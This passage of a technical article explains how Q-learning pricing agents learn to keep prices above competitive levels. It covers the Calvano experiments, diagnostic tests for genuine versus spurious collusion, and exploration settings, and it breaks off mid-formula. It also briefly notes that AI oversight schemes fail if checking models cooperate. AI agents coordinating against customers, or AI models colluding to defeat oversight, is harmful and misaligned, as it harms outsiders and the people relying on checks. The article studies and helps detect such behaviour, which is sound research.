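# How training settings decide whether learning agents coordinate against outsiders

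## Learning agents, outsiders and the standard pricing experiment

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have earned more. When several such programs train in the same environment, each one's reward depends on what the others do, and the group can drift into an arrangement that nobody asked for. The best-studied case concerns prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two pricing programs competed repeatedly for the same simulated customers. Each was trained to maximise only its own profit. They could not exchange messages, had no instruction to cooperate, and started with no knowledge of the market. They still settled on prices well above the competitive level, and captured about 85% of the extra profit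 that a single owner of both firms could have made.

Economists call any price above the competitive level supracompetitive, whatever the cause. Sellers collude only when they keep prices above that level because each would lose by undercutting the other.

### Who pays

The programs' extra profit came from their customers. These customers are outsiders, meaning parties outside the group of learning agents who are harmed by the agents' coordination. If the agents were bidders in an auction, the outsider would be the auctioneer, who earns less when they bid low. The idea has a precedent in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda that warns of harm to people "excluded from the cooperating set" and gives the everyday example of students sharing answers in an exam.

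The same behaviour is welcome in other settings. Two boats sharing a fishing ground can limit their catch so that the stock survives, much as two sellers can limit how far they undercut each other to keep prices up. In both cases, each agent gives up a quick gain at the other's expense, and both earn more over time. The textbook version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two simple learning agents can start out always defecting and end up cooperating. That is a success if the game affects nobody else, but it is a cartel if the players are firms and customers pay higher prices as a result.

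*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, separates settings where people want agents to cooperate from those where people want them to compete. It treats markets as the standard example of unwanted cooperation. Its other example is AI oversight, where several safety proposals have one model check or argue against another. These proposals fail if the two models cooperate, and the outsider is then the person relying on the check.

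An ordinary learning rule cannot distinguish these cases. Each agent's reward is only its own profit, so the customer's loss has no effect on training. A designer who wants agents to show restraint on the fishing ground but compete in the market needs to know which training choices produce restraint.

### The pricing game

Calvano and colleagues' market has two firms selling similar but not identical products. In every period both set a price at the same moment, customers choose, and the firms collect their profits. Then the next period begins with the same costs and the same demand. Each unit costs its seller 1 to make. Demand follows the logit model, a standard formula for how buyers divide themselves among competing options. With the baseline numbers filled in, the share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

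q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 sets how readily customers switch, and a smaller number would make more of them switch over a small price difference. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. Seller 1's profit for the period is (p₁ − 1) × q₁, its margin times its share.

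Two prices anchor everything that follows. The competitive equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium of the game played once, the point at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone. It lies at about 1.473. The monopoly price, which maximises the two firms' joint profit, is about 1.925. *Market Signal Injection* (2026), a study that puts language models into the same market, gives the matching profits per seller as 0.2229 and 0.3375. The formula yields the rest:

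| Prices | Share of customers per seller | Customers who buy nothing | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1.473 (competitive) | 0.471 | 6% | 0.223 |
| Both 1.78 | 0.415 | 17% | 0.322 |
| Both 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.365 | 27% | 0.338 |
| One 1.66, the other 1.925 | 0.624 and 0.216 | 16% | 0.412 and 0.200 |
| One 1.66, the other 1.78 | 0.531 and 0.333 | 14% | 0.350 and 0.259 |

The fourth row shows why high prices are surprising. If both firms charge the monopoly price, either can raise its profit that period from 0.338 to 0.412 by cutting its price to 1.66, while the other firm's profit drops to 0.200. In a game played once, this incentive lowers prices to 1.473. Moving from competitive to monopoly prices raises the two sellers' combined profit by 0.23 per period. Customers, the outsiders here, lose about 0.39 by the usual measure of consumer surplus for logit demand, partly because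 those who still buy pay more and partly because a fifth of the market stops buying.

Each program chooses one of 15 equally spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The range starts slightly below the competitive price and ends slightly above the monopoly price.

### How a Q-learner sets its price

Both programs use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the long-run payoff of each action in each state. The state consists of the prices both firms charged in the last k periods, where k is the agent's memory. The baseline sets k = 1, so an agent sees only the previous period's two prices. Each firm has 15 possible prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and each agent has a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 Q-values. An agent with k = 0 cannot react to anything its rival did.

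After each period the agent revises one cell of its table, the one for the state it was in and the price it chose:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

In this formula, s is the state, a is the chosen price and π is the profit it just earned. The next state is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value the agent currently has for any price in that state, which is its estimate of how good that state is. The discount factor δ is the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's. At the baseline of 0.95, a steady profit stream is worth 20 times one period's profit. The learning rate α is the fraction of the way an estimate moves towards each new observation. At the baseline of 0.15, less than 4% of the starting value remains after 20 updates.

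Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last period. If they kept that price, each would earn 0.322 per period, worth 0.322 × 20 = 6.44 in the long run. One agent tries a cut to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.78, and earns 0.350. Its old Q-value for this cut was 6.40, and its best Q-value in the next state, with last prices of 1.66 and 1.78, is 6.10. The new observation is 0.350 + 0.95 × 6.10 = 6.145, and the revised estimate is 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × 6.145 = 6.362. The cut earned more that period than staying at 1.78 would have, but its Q-value fell because it led to a lower-valued state. If the next state had been worth 6.44 instead of 6.10, the same cut would have raised the estimate to 6.410. The agent can therefore come to rate an undercut poorly even though its program contains no reference to rivals, retaliation or cooperation.

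An agent that always picked the price with the highest Q-value would never find out about the others. Q-learners therefore explore. With probability ε, the exploration rate, the agent picks one of the 15 prices at random; otherwise it takes the one it currently rates best. Calvano and colleagues let this rate fall over time according to

ε = exp(−βt)

where t counts periods and β is the exploration decay. A larger β means that exploration dies out sooner and that there is less of it in total. At the baseline value of β = 4 × 10⁻⁶ the agent starts out choosing entirely at random, still does so 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and about 2% after a million. Over a whole run, random exploration alone visits each of the 3,375 cells about 20 times. The Q-values begin at the long-run profit the agent would earn against a rival that always priced at random, which is a fair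 description of its rival at the start.

### The baseline result

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions at these settings, each with a fresh pair of agents. They counted a session as finished once neither agent's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 states for 100,000 periods in a row. To compare outcomes they used the profit gain, written Δ:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

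A value of 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is full monopoly. An average profit of 0.32 gives (0.32 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229) = 0.0971 / 0.1146, or about 0.85. This is the baseline result, where the mean over the 1,000 sessions was 0.849, with a standard deviation of 0.112. A sweep over many values of α and β also produced high profits.

Sessions varied a good deal around the average. The two agents settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37%, each held a constant price but the two prices differed, and in the remaining third or so, the pair cycled through several prices, usually two. Identical programs with identical settings reach different outcomes depending on chance events in their shared history.

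A Δ of 0.1 is not a sign of coordination. The 15 available prices do not include the exact competitive price, and if both agents charge the nearest price above it, Δ is about 0.12.

The result has held up in a newer study. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 new pairs in the same market and found a mean price index of 0.668. The price index is the same kind of ratio as Δ but uses prices instead of profits, so the two values can't be compared directly. An index of 0.668 corresponds to a price of about 1.775. If both sellers charge that price, each earns roughly 0.322 and Δ is close to 0.87, which is about the same effect as in the earlier study. Δ is higher than the price index because profit barely changes near the monopoly price, so sellers who raise their prices two thirds of the way there gain most of the extra profit. Calvano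 and colleagues attribute the high prices to learned punishment of price cuts, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reject that explanation.

### Why one learner's guarantee fails for two

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner's Q-values converge to the true ones, and its behaviour becomes optimal, if the environment follows fixed rules, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and some further technical conditions hold. Under these conditions, starting values and exploration schedules affect how long learning takes but not its final result.

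A second learner removes the fixed rules. Take the state in which both firms last charged 1.78. An agent that charges 1.78 again earns 0.322 if its rival does the same. If the rival has meanwhile learned to answer with 1.66, the same price in the same state earns 0.259 and leads to a different next state. The agent's Q-value blends both kinds of observation, and the older ones describe a rival that has since changed its behaviour. The rival has the same trouble in reverse, with the first agent as its moving target. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary, and the survey *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) is blunt that Q-learning loses its guarantee of an optimal policy there. (The baseline experiment would miss the theorem's conditions even with one learner, since 20 random visits per cell is a long way from trying everything forever.)

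The agents may then never settle, or they may settle on behaviour that is not the best reply to the other's. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, agents that learn as if they were alone may fail to converge outside a few special cases, yet often do acceptably in practice. Calvano and colleagues likewise found that nearly all their sessions settled, but they could establish this only by running them. Theory has since covered some small games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but even that proof relies on self-play, where an agent trains against itself.

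Training settings matter because the guarantee no longer holds. What one agent has learned by the time the other stops experimenting affects the strategy the other keeps, so the amount of exploration, the learning rate and the starting values can all change what the agents finally learn, as well as how fast they learn it. Agents trained to maximise profit in the same market can therefore end up charging competitive prices under some settings and near-monopoly prices under others.

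### Why pricing, and how far from a real market

The pricing game is appealing partly for its convenience, since few other multi-agent problems have such clear benchmarks. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, point out that costs and demand are known in a simulation but not in field data. An experimenter can therefore compute the competitive and monopoly outcomes exactly, change one setting, and see how far the agents move between them.

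Bichler and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms helped to price about a third of some 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015, and a count of more than 130 companies selling pricing software in 2021. Competition law is poorly suited to such pricing. As Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains, American law has targeted secret agreements between sellers for over a century, but two programs that learn separately make no such agreement. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) describe the threat similarly in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*. Neither firm is an adversary and each agent serves its own firm, but consumers pay the higher prices.

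The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. In areas with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted it but not when only one had (as summarised in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, 2026). An earlier version of the study put the increase at 28%. This pattern is what one would expect if the interaction between the programs mattered, and it is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station price better on its own. The study cannot show what learning rule the software used or how its makers trained it.

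Every setting in the simulations is visible, but it is uncertain how closely they resemble commercial practice. Bichler and colleagues see no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) leaves open whether firms' systems learn by anything like randomised trial and error, since every random price costs a real firm money. The simulated market is also unusually stable. Calvano and colleagues concede that they left out lasting shocks to one firm's costs or demand. Such shocks would make it hard for a rival to tell whether a price cut was an attempt to steal customers or a response to cheaper supplies.

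The most serious gap between the experiment and real markets is probably the time agents take to learn. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, agents needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) conclude in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. Calvano and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that profits begin to climb long before the agents settle, and that firms can do much of the training in simulation before they use a program with customers. On present evidence, the experiment is a better guide to which settings push prices up or down than to how high prices will go in a real market.

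## Testing whether high prices come from coordination

A designer who finds high prices at the end of a training run still has to work out why they are high. The agents may be colluding, or one of them could earn more by cutting its price but has never discovered this. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion.

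The remedy for high prices depends on whether they come from poor learning or from collusion. An agent that has overlooked a profitable price cut needs to learn better, for example by exploring more, and prices should then fall. Colluding agents already respond well to each other, so better learning may leave prices where they are. It could even raise them, since profits in the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues tended to be highest when the agents explored a lot. Stopping collusion means removing something it depends on, such as the agents' memory of past prices or the weight they give to future profit.

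The 2023 simulations produced both kinds of high price in one market, and nobody could have told them apart from the price level alone. Two firms sold identical products that cost 1 to make, and customers would pay up to 2. In the first runs the agents had no memory, so they could not retaliate and collusion was impossible. Those that explored at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Others explored only because their Q-values started far too high. Each price they tried turned out worse than expected, so they moved on to another, and they ended up charging well above cost. In further runs, agents with one period of memory and a high discount factor explored at random and earned more than 80% of monopoly profit, which Calvano and colleagues regard as genuine collusion.

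### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues (2020) based their case for collusion mainly on a test of trained pairs of agents. Once both agents had settled, the researchers overrode one for a single period and made it charge whatever would earn it most against its rival's current price. From the next period on, both agents followed their learned strategies again.

In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival responded to a forced price cut of any size by lowering its own price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The agent that had made the forced cut also charged a low price in that period. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced that agent's discounted profit by 3–4%, and across all pairs it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

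Two further results suggest that this was punishment. After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them again, which is hard to explain if prices were drifting back to a resting point. Across the settings for α and β, harsher responses were associated with higher profits (correlation 0.76).

The pattern has appeared in repeated tests, though researchers disagree about what it proves. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on their 1,024 pairs, and the rival's price fell after the cut in 1,013 of them. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of cases, gaining 0.035 on average in the period it was made and losing 0.208 afterwards. The test also gave sensible results in the 2023 simulations, where the correct answer was known in some cases. Price cuts provoked retaliation among the patient agents with memory, but not among agents whose high prices could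 not have been collusive.

### A market with only two prices

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel showed that a pair of agents can produce this pattern without being in equilibrium. The 2022 working paper version of *Artificial Collusion* reduces the market to two prices, the competitive 1.473 and the monopoly 1.925, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.368 and its rival earns 0.118.

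An agent that remembers one period now has only four states and therefore 16 possible strategies, so we can check every pair of strategies. Five strategies matter here. The table gives the price each one sets after each possible outcome of the previous period.

| Strategy | Both were high | Only the rival was low | Only the agent itself was low | Both were low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | low | low | low | low |
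| Grim trigger | high | low | low | low |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | high | low | low | high |
| Firm A | high | high | low | high |
| Firm B | high | low | high | high |

Two firms can show the punishment pattern from the 2020 experiment without colluding. Suppose firms A and B both charge the high price and an experimenter forces A to cut its price. In the next period both charge the low price, and in the period after that both return to the high one. A gains 0.030 from the cut and loses 0.115 a period later, a net loss for any discount factor above 0.27. But A never reacts when B undercuts it, so B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. B keeps charging the high price because it has failed to learn this.

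Forcing B to cut its price would reveal this immediately, because A would keep its price high and B would profit from the cut. Anyone using the test should therefore apply it to both agents. With 15 prices there are far more strategies, and one-period cuts cover only a small part of what an agent could try.

At a discount factor of 0.95, the two-price market has three equilibria, and in each one both Q-learners use the same strategy: always low, grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift. The last two count as collusive because they respond to a price cut with a low price. Grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only when the exploration rate falls below 0.515, and win-stay-lose-shift only when it falls below 0.292. At higher rates, the rival picks prices at random too often for an agent to profit from keeping its own price high.

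In 1,000 training runs, 41% of pairs ended in win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4% in grim trigger and 3.6% in always low. The other 53% or so were not in equilibrium, meaning that at least one agent could have done better with a different strategy. Yet both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time. Colluding pairs can account for at most 43 of those 75 percentage points, and the rest came from pairs that were not in equilibrium. Identical settings can thus produce genuine collusion in one run and a failure to learn in another. This supports another complaint in the working paper, that the 2020 results on forced cuts are averages over many sessions and individual pairs may have behaved very differently.

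*Artificial Collusion* also questions whether a sensible firm would use Q-learning at all. At a discount factor of 0.95, a firm earns 99.9% of its discounted profit in the first 165 periods, when the agents are still pricing almost entirely at random. Q-learning also does badly against Exp3, a standard algorithm that chooses prices with probabilities based on their past earnings. At a discount factor of 0.9999, when one of two Q-learning firms switched to Exp3, its profit rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and the other firm's fell from 0.49 to 0.26. These profits are measured on a scale like Δ that counts discounted profit from the first period of training.

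The working paper version of *Artificial Collusion* sets five conditions for a convincing claim of algorithmic collusion: demand is random, firms do not know the demand curve, firms try to maximise profit, nobody synchronises when the firms start, and the algorithm also does well against reasonable competitors. The journal version, published in 2026, adds that both firms must commit to the same algorithm and settings and start at the same moment, which suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

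These are good reasons for a competition authority not to be alarmed. They are less relevant to someone who trains a group of agents in simulation, because that person gives every agent the same algorithm, starts them together and can run them for millions of periods.

### Forcing a price rise

If low prices after a forced cut are a penalty for undercutting, a forced price rise should not cause low prices too. An agent that raises its price sends customers to its rival, which has no reason to retaliate. But *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that price rises also set off price wars. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this by forcing one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of their 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices then recovered as they had after a forced cut.

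Epivent and Lambin also observed agents that settled on outcomes worse for themselves than the competitive equilibrium and penalised deviations from them. The agents seem to penalise deviations from whatever outcome the pair has settled on, even if it is bad for them.

In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues argue that this is still genuine collusion. Grim trigger, the textbook collusive strategy, also responds to any departure from the agreed price with low prices, even when the departure is a price increase. They are right about the logic, and their critics accept in both papers that an equilibrium can contain such behaviour. Calvano and colleagues concede that it is puzzling for agents to learn this by trial and error. A forced price rise therefore cannot disprove collusion, but it does show that the response to a cut is not evidence that an agent detects and punishes undercutting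 in particular.

### Computing the best response

Agents collude in the strict sense only if no deviation pays, however long or complicated. With learning switched off, this can be checked exactly. The partner's strategy is then a fixed table that gives one price for each of the 225 states, so the other agent faces a problem with fixed rules. Dynamic programming solves it:

V(s) = max over p of [π(p, f(s)) + δ × V(p, f(s))]

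Here f(s) is the price the partner charges in state s, p is the agent's own price, and π is the agent's profit for the period. V(s) is the most the agent can earn from state s onwards. The best-response gain is the percentage by which V(s), starting from the prices where the pair settled, exceeds what the agent earns from the same prices with its learned strategy.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a mean gain of 17.5% and a median of 16.2%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing an exact best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair. A partner that always charged 1.78 would allow a gain of only about 10%, so the higher average suggests that agents could often get their partners to charge even more.

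This appears to contradict the 2020 findings. Calvano and colleagues reported that both agents were playing best responses in about half of their sessions, at least at the prices the agents reached. The average loss from imperfect play there was 0.2%, and they concluded that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting these agents.

An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Two agents have settled at a price of 1.78, where each earns 0.322 per period, a discounted total of 6.44. One cuts its price to 1.66 and earns 0.350 that period. In the next period its partner charges 1.54. The agent's learned strategy also sets 1.54, which earns it 0.250, and both then return to 1.78. Cutting the price is worth 0.350 + 0.95 × 0.250 + 0.95² × 6.44 = 6.40, slightly less than staying at 1.78.

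Now suppose that the agent instead stays at 1.66 in the second period and earns 0.230. The pair has hardly ever visited the resulting state, and the partner's table happens to contain the monopoly price of 1.925 there. If the partner then keeps charging that price for as long as the agent stays at 1.66, the agent earns 0.412 in every later period. Its plan is worth 0.350 + 0.95 × 0.230 + 0.95² × 8.24, or about 8.0, which is a gain of 24%. A check that changes one price and then returns the agent to its learned strategy would show only the small loss.

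Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% comes from a check of this narrower kind. The 2020 description supports this interpretation, though it doesn't confirm it. It mentions solving a system of linear equations, and the equations are linear only if the agent's own later choices are held fixed. The training also differed, because the newer study stopped every run after 2 million periods whether or not the strategies had stabilised. When five pairs were retrained under the original stopping rule, the mean gain fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are very few, but longer training alone seems unlikely to explain the remaining gap between 10.4% and 0.2%.

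A Q-learner that rarely explores tries one unusual price and then returns to its learned strategy, so it mostly experiences the deviations that lose money. The narrow check therefore helps predict whether prices will stay high if the same agents keep learning. The full best response shows whether a better learner would have a reason to deviate, and on that measure most of these pairs are not colluding. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that prices stay high because the agents stopped exploring before they found the profitable deviations.

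### Counting where prices can settle

Prices may recover reliably after a forced cut for a simpler reason than punishment. When learning is off, each state leads to exactly one next state. There are only 225 states, so prices must eventually either stay constant or repeat in a cycle. Either outcome is called an attractor. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced the path from every state in every pair and found that in 914 of the 1,024 pairs (89%), all 225 states led to the same attractor. Prices in those pairs will recover from any disturbance, so the recovery doesn't show why the rival reacted.

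They also ran the test on pairs of random Q-tables that had never been trained. These pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs. Trained pairs also returned faster, in about 5 periods instead of 14, and were more likely to end at a high price.

Calvano and colleagues had already found nearly the same thing in 2020, when 92% of their sessions returned to the long-run prices from every possible state. They took this as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after any disruption. A single attractor is compatible with collusion. In the two-price market, two agents that play win-stay-lose-shift are in a collusive equilibrium, and they return to the high price from any state within two periods. Finding a single attractor only means that recovery after a disruption can't be used as evidence of collusion.

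It also weakens the argument based on small price cuts, after which prices fell further before recovering. A lookup table can produce any sequence of prices during the recovery, including much lower ones. But this does not explain why trained pairs pass through low prices so regularly, a pattern that makes a one-period cut unprofitable.

A different check replaces the partner with a scripted one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each agent with a program that charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then charged the competitive price permanently. Within four periods, 77% of agents had undercut this partner, and they never returned to cooperation. Punishment rules that the researchers wrote by hand worked in the same 225-state table, so the format of the strategies did not cause the failure. The result shows that most agents had no general rule for dealing with retaliation. However,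 they had never met such a partner in training, so an agent could fail this test and still have a strategy that works against its own partner.

### Changing partners

Rematching directly tests whether agents can coordinate with anyone other than the partner they trained with, by pairing agents from separate training runs. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues rematched agents with exploration off but learning still on. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the agents adapted. They settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit than before rematching. Turning exploration back on restored the original level.

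Prices do not recover when learning is off. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso formed 2,000 new pairs of agents, and the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to an average price of about 1.53. If both sellers charged that price, Δ would be roughly 0.2, so similar amounts of coordination survive at first in the two experiments. The index was no better for agents from pairs that had settled on the same price, at 0.138.

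Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had found that profits collapsed even more completely in a version of the market with 20 prices and several cost levels. Their agents reached profit gains of 0.70 to 0.87 in training. When the agents were paired with new partners and learning was turned off, profits fell to the competitive level on average and stayed there however long the agents played. If the new partner also had a different production cost, the profit gain dropped by 72% on average. When the agents kept learning, profits slowly recovered to a fairly high level, even without exploration.

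Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting: each strategy is too closely tailored to the agent it trained with. They examined two pairs that had settled on the same high price and found that the strategies differed greatly at other prices. When they matched one agent from each pair, prices could settle in several places, none of which was the price both agents had charged in training.

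Agents that could see only their own last price, not their rival's, were an important exception. At some cost levels they still learned to earn high profits, and they kept them with new partners. They had too little information to tailor their strategies to one particular rival. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, showed that agents can also learn a punishment scheme without seeing their rival's prices. They learn to punish themselves, so that a price cut is costly even if the rival never reacts. Checking whether a program reads its competitors' prices is therefore not enough to rule out collusion.

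A price collapse after rematching does not rule out collusion, because two collusive strategies may not fit together. In the two-price market, win-stay-lose-shift and grim trigger are each collusive when both agents use them. But if an agent using one is paired with an agent using the other after a period of low prices, the grim-trigger agent charges the low price forever while its partner alternates between the two prices. Rematching shows whether coordination persists when an agent gets a new partner, which is what matters to customers when a firm deploys a pretrained agent against an unfamiliar competitor. The best-response calculation tests whether the original pair was colluding.

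### Which tests to run

The designer should first check the price level. If Δ is well above the roughly 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce, the designer should compute the best-response gain separately for every pair to diagnose whether the high prices come from coordination. A gain of a fraction of a percent may just reflect the gaps between available prices.

| Test | Warning sign | What it means for the designer |
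|---|---|---|
| Best response, high prices | Almost no gain for either agent | The pair is colluding. More exploration is unlikely to help, so change memory, discounting, partners or rewards. |
| Best response, any prices | Large gain for at least one agent | Learning has failed. Improve exploration or updating, retrain, and measure prices again. |
| Forced cut, on each agent in turn | The cut loses money | Prices will probably stay high if the same agents go on learning. If the cut pays, the agent has missed even a simple improvement. |
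| Forced rise | The rival cuts its price | The pair resists change in both directions. Do not describe its response to a cut as punishment for cheating. |
| Attractor count | Every state leads to the same high prices | A temporary disturbance will not bring prices down for long. With several attractors, repeat the other tests from many starting states. |
| Rematching, learning off | Prices stay high | The agents can coordinate with strangers, so separating them will not protect customers. |
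| Rematching, learning on | Prices fall and then recover | New partners bring only temporary relief. The recovery time shows how long it lasts. |
| Retraining without memory | Prices stay high | Agents that remember nothing cannot retaliate, so these high prices are a failure to learn. |

The last test can provide evidence against collusion but can't confirm it. Removing memory shrinks each agent's table from 3,375 entries to 15, which makes learning far easier. Prices may then fall because the agents have stopped making mistakes, even if they were never colluding.

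When agents use neural networks, there are usually too many states to compute an exact best response. A designer can instead freeze one agent and train a new one against it. If the new agent earns more than the original partner did, a profitable deviation exists. If it does not, it may have failed to learn, so it helps to train several new agents with different learning methods before concluding that the original pair is colluding.

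## Choosing an exploration schedule and starting values

A Q-learning agent can learn what a price earns only by charging it. The exploration schedule sets how many such trials the agent gets and when. Researchers disagree about how exploration affects prices. In the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, agents that explored more tended to earn higher profits, but other researchers think prices are high because agents explore too little. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments behind them changed different parts of the schedule.

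### Slower decay and higher profits

Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of agents at 10,000 combinations of settings, using 100 values each for the learning rate α and the exploration decay β. The learning rate ranged from 0.025 to 0.25, and the decay from close to zero to 2 × 10⁻⁵, five times the baseline. Through random exploration alone, an agent visits each cell of its table about four times with the fastest decay and about 450 times with the slowest.

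The average Δ stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across the grid. It tended to be highest when α and β were both low, meaning that agents forgot slowly and explored for a long time, but setting either too low reduced it. Agents that explored more also played best responses to each other more often. About half of the pairs did so at the baseline, while pairs near the fast end of the grid often did not. Even at the worst point on the grid, imperfect play cost an agent only 1.2% of its profit on average.

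In the sweep, more exploration removed simple mistakes without bringing prices down. If mistakes had kept prices high, Δ should have fallen as equilibrium play became more frequent, but across the grid the correlation between the two was weakly positive, at 0.12. The equilibrium check probably covers only brief deviations, though, and most similar pairs fail the full best-response test, so mistakes may still contribute to the remaining high prices.

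The sweep also leaves out very short schedules, because Calvano and colleagues chose four visits per cell as the minimum that could allow decent learning. It includes no runs in which exploration continues indefinitely.

### The case against too little exploration

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied a few Q-learning agents that each ran a fleet of household batteries, buying and selling electricity. The agents observed past market prices and their own payoffs, but not their rivals' actions. They soon reached outcomes that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin argue could be due to imperfect exploration.

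Abada and Lambin also looked for remedies. In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an early version of their work, they added a player that aimed to maximise the benefit to society as a whole, but it made little difference. Giving each small generator its own independent algorithm looked more promising, as did letting a regulated participant, such as the grid operator, trade in the market while the algorithms were still learning. Intervening that early makes sense if the problem lies in what agents try during training, because after exploration has ended it would be too late to change what they have learned.

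*Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024) makes the argument more precise with two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. Because the learners have no memory, any cooperation between them is a failure to learn. With a constant exploration rate and unlimited training, they do not end up cooperating. But if both come to rate cooperation above defection at some point and exploration then fades too quickly, they never learn to defect. Each period of joint cooperation confirms their high estimate of cooperation, and they get fewer and fewer chances to correct their low estimate of defection. Fast decay is enough to cause this, but it is not the only possible cause.

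Abada and colleagues then simulated a Cournot market, in which sellers choose quantities and the price depends on the total. The agents remembered one period and could observe the price. Three versions of the agents ended training with exploration rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Agents that explored more cooperated less afterwards. Abada and colleagues recommend ruling out insufficient exploration before asking whether collusion is genuine.

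### Exploration that fades and exploration that lasts

Calvano and colleagues varied how slowly exploration fades, while Abada and colleagues varied how much remains at the end. The difference is large because, with exponential decay, an agent can expect to make only ε/β more random choices. At the baseline, this comes to 250,000 choices at the start of training but only about 84 after 2 million periods. With 15 prices to choose from, the agent can then expect to try any particular price cut at random only five or six more times.

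An agent that explores at a constant 1% rate tries the same price cut about once every 1,500 periods, or nearly 700 times in a million. If the cut is profitable, the agent will learn this, even if the cut only becomes profitable later because the agent's rival has changed.

Longer deviations are much harder to find. At a 1% exploration rate, an agent randomly picks a particular low price twice in a row about once in 2.25 million periods. At 10%, it does so about once in 22,500. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated best responses and found that the profitable deviations are often longer plans. A low constant rate will expose pairs that have missed a simple undercut, but it may leave those longer plans undiscovered.

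The two groups also differ in whether genuine collusion was possible. It was impossible in the theoretical model of Abada and colleagues, so better learning could only reduce cooperation. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves a similar long-run result for memoryless agents that never completely stop exploring. For patient agents with memory, however, charging a high price can be the best response to a rival that would retaliate. Exploring before they settle can help them find such a strategy.

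Too much exploration at the end could still disrupt coordination. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022) found that agents with one period of memory cooperated more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when they gave future rewards a lot of weight, explored little and learned slowly, with cooperation reaching up to 80%. In the two-price market of Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, collusive equilibria exist at exploration rates of up to about 50%, so a rate of 10% would not rule out collusion there. Collusion in the Cournot market may withstand less exploration.

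Exploration early in training can help agents coordinate, but exploration that continues after they settle can disrupt outcomes that last only because neither agent tries alternatives. Simply slowing the decay of exploration adds more early exploration, which may raise prices.

### Working out an exploration budget

Whether a schedule explores enough depends on the size of the agent's table as well as on β. Take agents with one period of memory. For random exploration alone to reach a given cell, every agent must have picked its price at random last period, those prices must match the cell's state, and the agent must now pick the cell's price at random. With n sellers and m prices, the probability of this is (ε/m) multiplied by itself n + 1 times. Adding it up over a whole run gives

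random visits per cell ≈ 1 / [(n + 1) × β × mⁿ⁺¹]

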